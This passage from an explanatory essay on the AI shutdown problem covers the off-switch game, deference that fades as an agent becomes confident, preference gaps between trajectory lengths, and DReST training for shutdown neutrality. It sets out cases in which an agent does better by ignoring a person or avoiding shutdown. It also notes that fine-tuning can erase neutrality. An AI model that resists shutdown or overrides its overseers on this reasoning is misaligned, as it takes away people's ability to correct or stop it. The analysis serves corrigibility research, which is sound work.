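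Uncertainty about human objectives can put the preference gap in the right place, between histories of different lengths. An agent that learned what a person wants only from tasks of equal length may know her rewards only up to an unknown constant *c* per step. It can then rank histories of the same length but not histories of different lengths. If *c* has no limits, no improvement to one of two different-length histories will make the agent prefer it, but the agent again has trouble ranking actions that affect when it shuts down.

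The person can close this gap by saying what she wants. Suppose she would rather the agent stopped than spent ten more steps on a task whose known rewards add up to 5. Then 5 + 10*c* must be negative, so *c* is below −0.5. An agent that aims to serve her has a reason to ask about such choices. If it assumes nothing about her rationality, it can't determine *c* from her answers, but then it can't rank histories of the same length either.

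Events after shutdown could also separate histories by length, if the aftermath depends on when the agent stops and not on what it did before. That condition is doubtful for an agent that has spent months changing how a warehouse runs. Other people could also give the agent evidence about the aftermath, and a lottery over shutdown weeks could reduce its beliefs to a single probability. After that, only an agent that treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it would still have a preference gap, and in the warehouse example a sweetening of just over 0.10 closed that gap.

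### Deference that fades with learning

An agent doesn't need a preference gap if it stops because it takes a person's request as evidence of what she wants. In the off-switch game, published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors in 2017, the agent takes a request to shut down as evidence that shutting down would best achieve its goal, as Cullen and colleagues describe it. Thorstad similarly argues against Thornley that an urgent request should make the agent think it more likely that continuing would be catastrophic, and that many agents would then want to stop.

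A simple calculation shows how learning can weaken an agent's motive to defer to a person. Suppose the agent's plan is worth 1 to her if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the agent thinks it is good with probability *p*. Acting without asking is worth 2*p* − 1. If she always recognises a bad plan and stops it, letting her decide is worth *p*. The advantage of deferring is therefore 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.4 to 0.01 as *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.99. If she judges wrongly 5% of the time, an agent more than 95% sure of its plan does better by ignoring her.

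The agent's motive to allow shutdown could last if it never became sure what she wanted. But her request to stop must still be evidence about whether stopping is good. It is not evidence if the agent thinks she is equally likely to want one thing or its exact opposite, and her behaviour fits both.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that deference can also fail when a rational person and an AI system share the same payoffs. If each sees only part of the situation, the system may do better by avoiding shutdown, and giving them more information can make it defer less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI system tries to satisfy human preferences. One of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task must not depend on each other.

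### How a gap in tastes compares

An agent could instead have several utility functions that agree about histories of the same length but disagree about how much an extra step is worth. As with the painting, no data can settle the disagreement. The table compares this taste-based gap with the belief-based ones.

| Source of the gap | Falls between the right pairs | Survives any sweetening | Survives evidence | Gives no motive to seek or avoid evidence |
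|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals of unknown reliability | No | No | Only if reliability keeps changing | No |
| Changing environment | No | No | Yes, if the law of change can vary | Not always |
| Human objectives | Yes, with an unknown constant per step | Only if the constant has no limits | No, if the person can answer | No |
| Events after shutdown | Only if the aftermath depends on timing alone | Only if its value has no limits | Mostly no | No |
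| Tastes | Yes, by design | Only if the disagreement has no limits | Yes | Yes, unless the agent treats its tastes as an open question |

The decision rule is still a problem. If an agent prefers one option only when all its utility functions rank it higher, some of those functions will still favour giving something up to delay shutdown, so this agent too may resist at random. Thornley's agent needs the additional disposition to compare options separately for each trajectory length. DReST is meant to produce the resulting behaviour without first giving the agent a set of utility functions.

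Further training could remove a taste-based gap. Thornley notes that the standard training environments for such agents always have a best policy that makes no random choices. In the language-model experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-14B's neutrality from 0.23 to 0.03. A developer who trained with DReST and then with ordinary rewards might therefore undo DReST's effect, although this is an inference from separate training runs.

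Another risk is that an agent reflects on its gaps, notices that they could lead it into a certain loss, as in the 120-ball urn, and completes its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, which would prevent the loss and leave the gaps in place. Elga and some other philosophers call this irrational, but Thornley replies that developers need only train agents to do it, whether or not it is rational.
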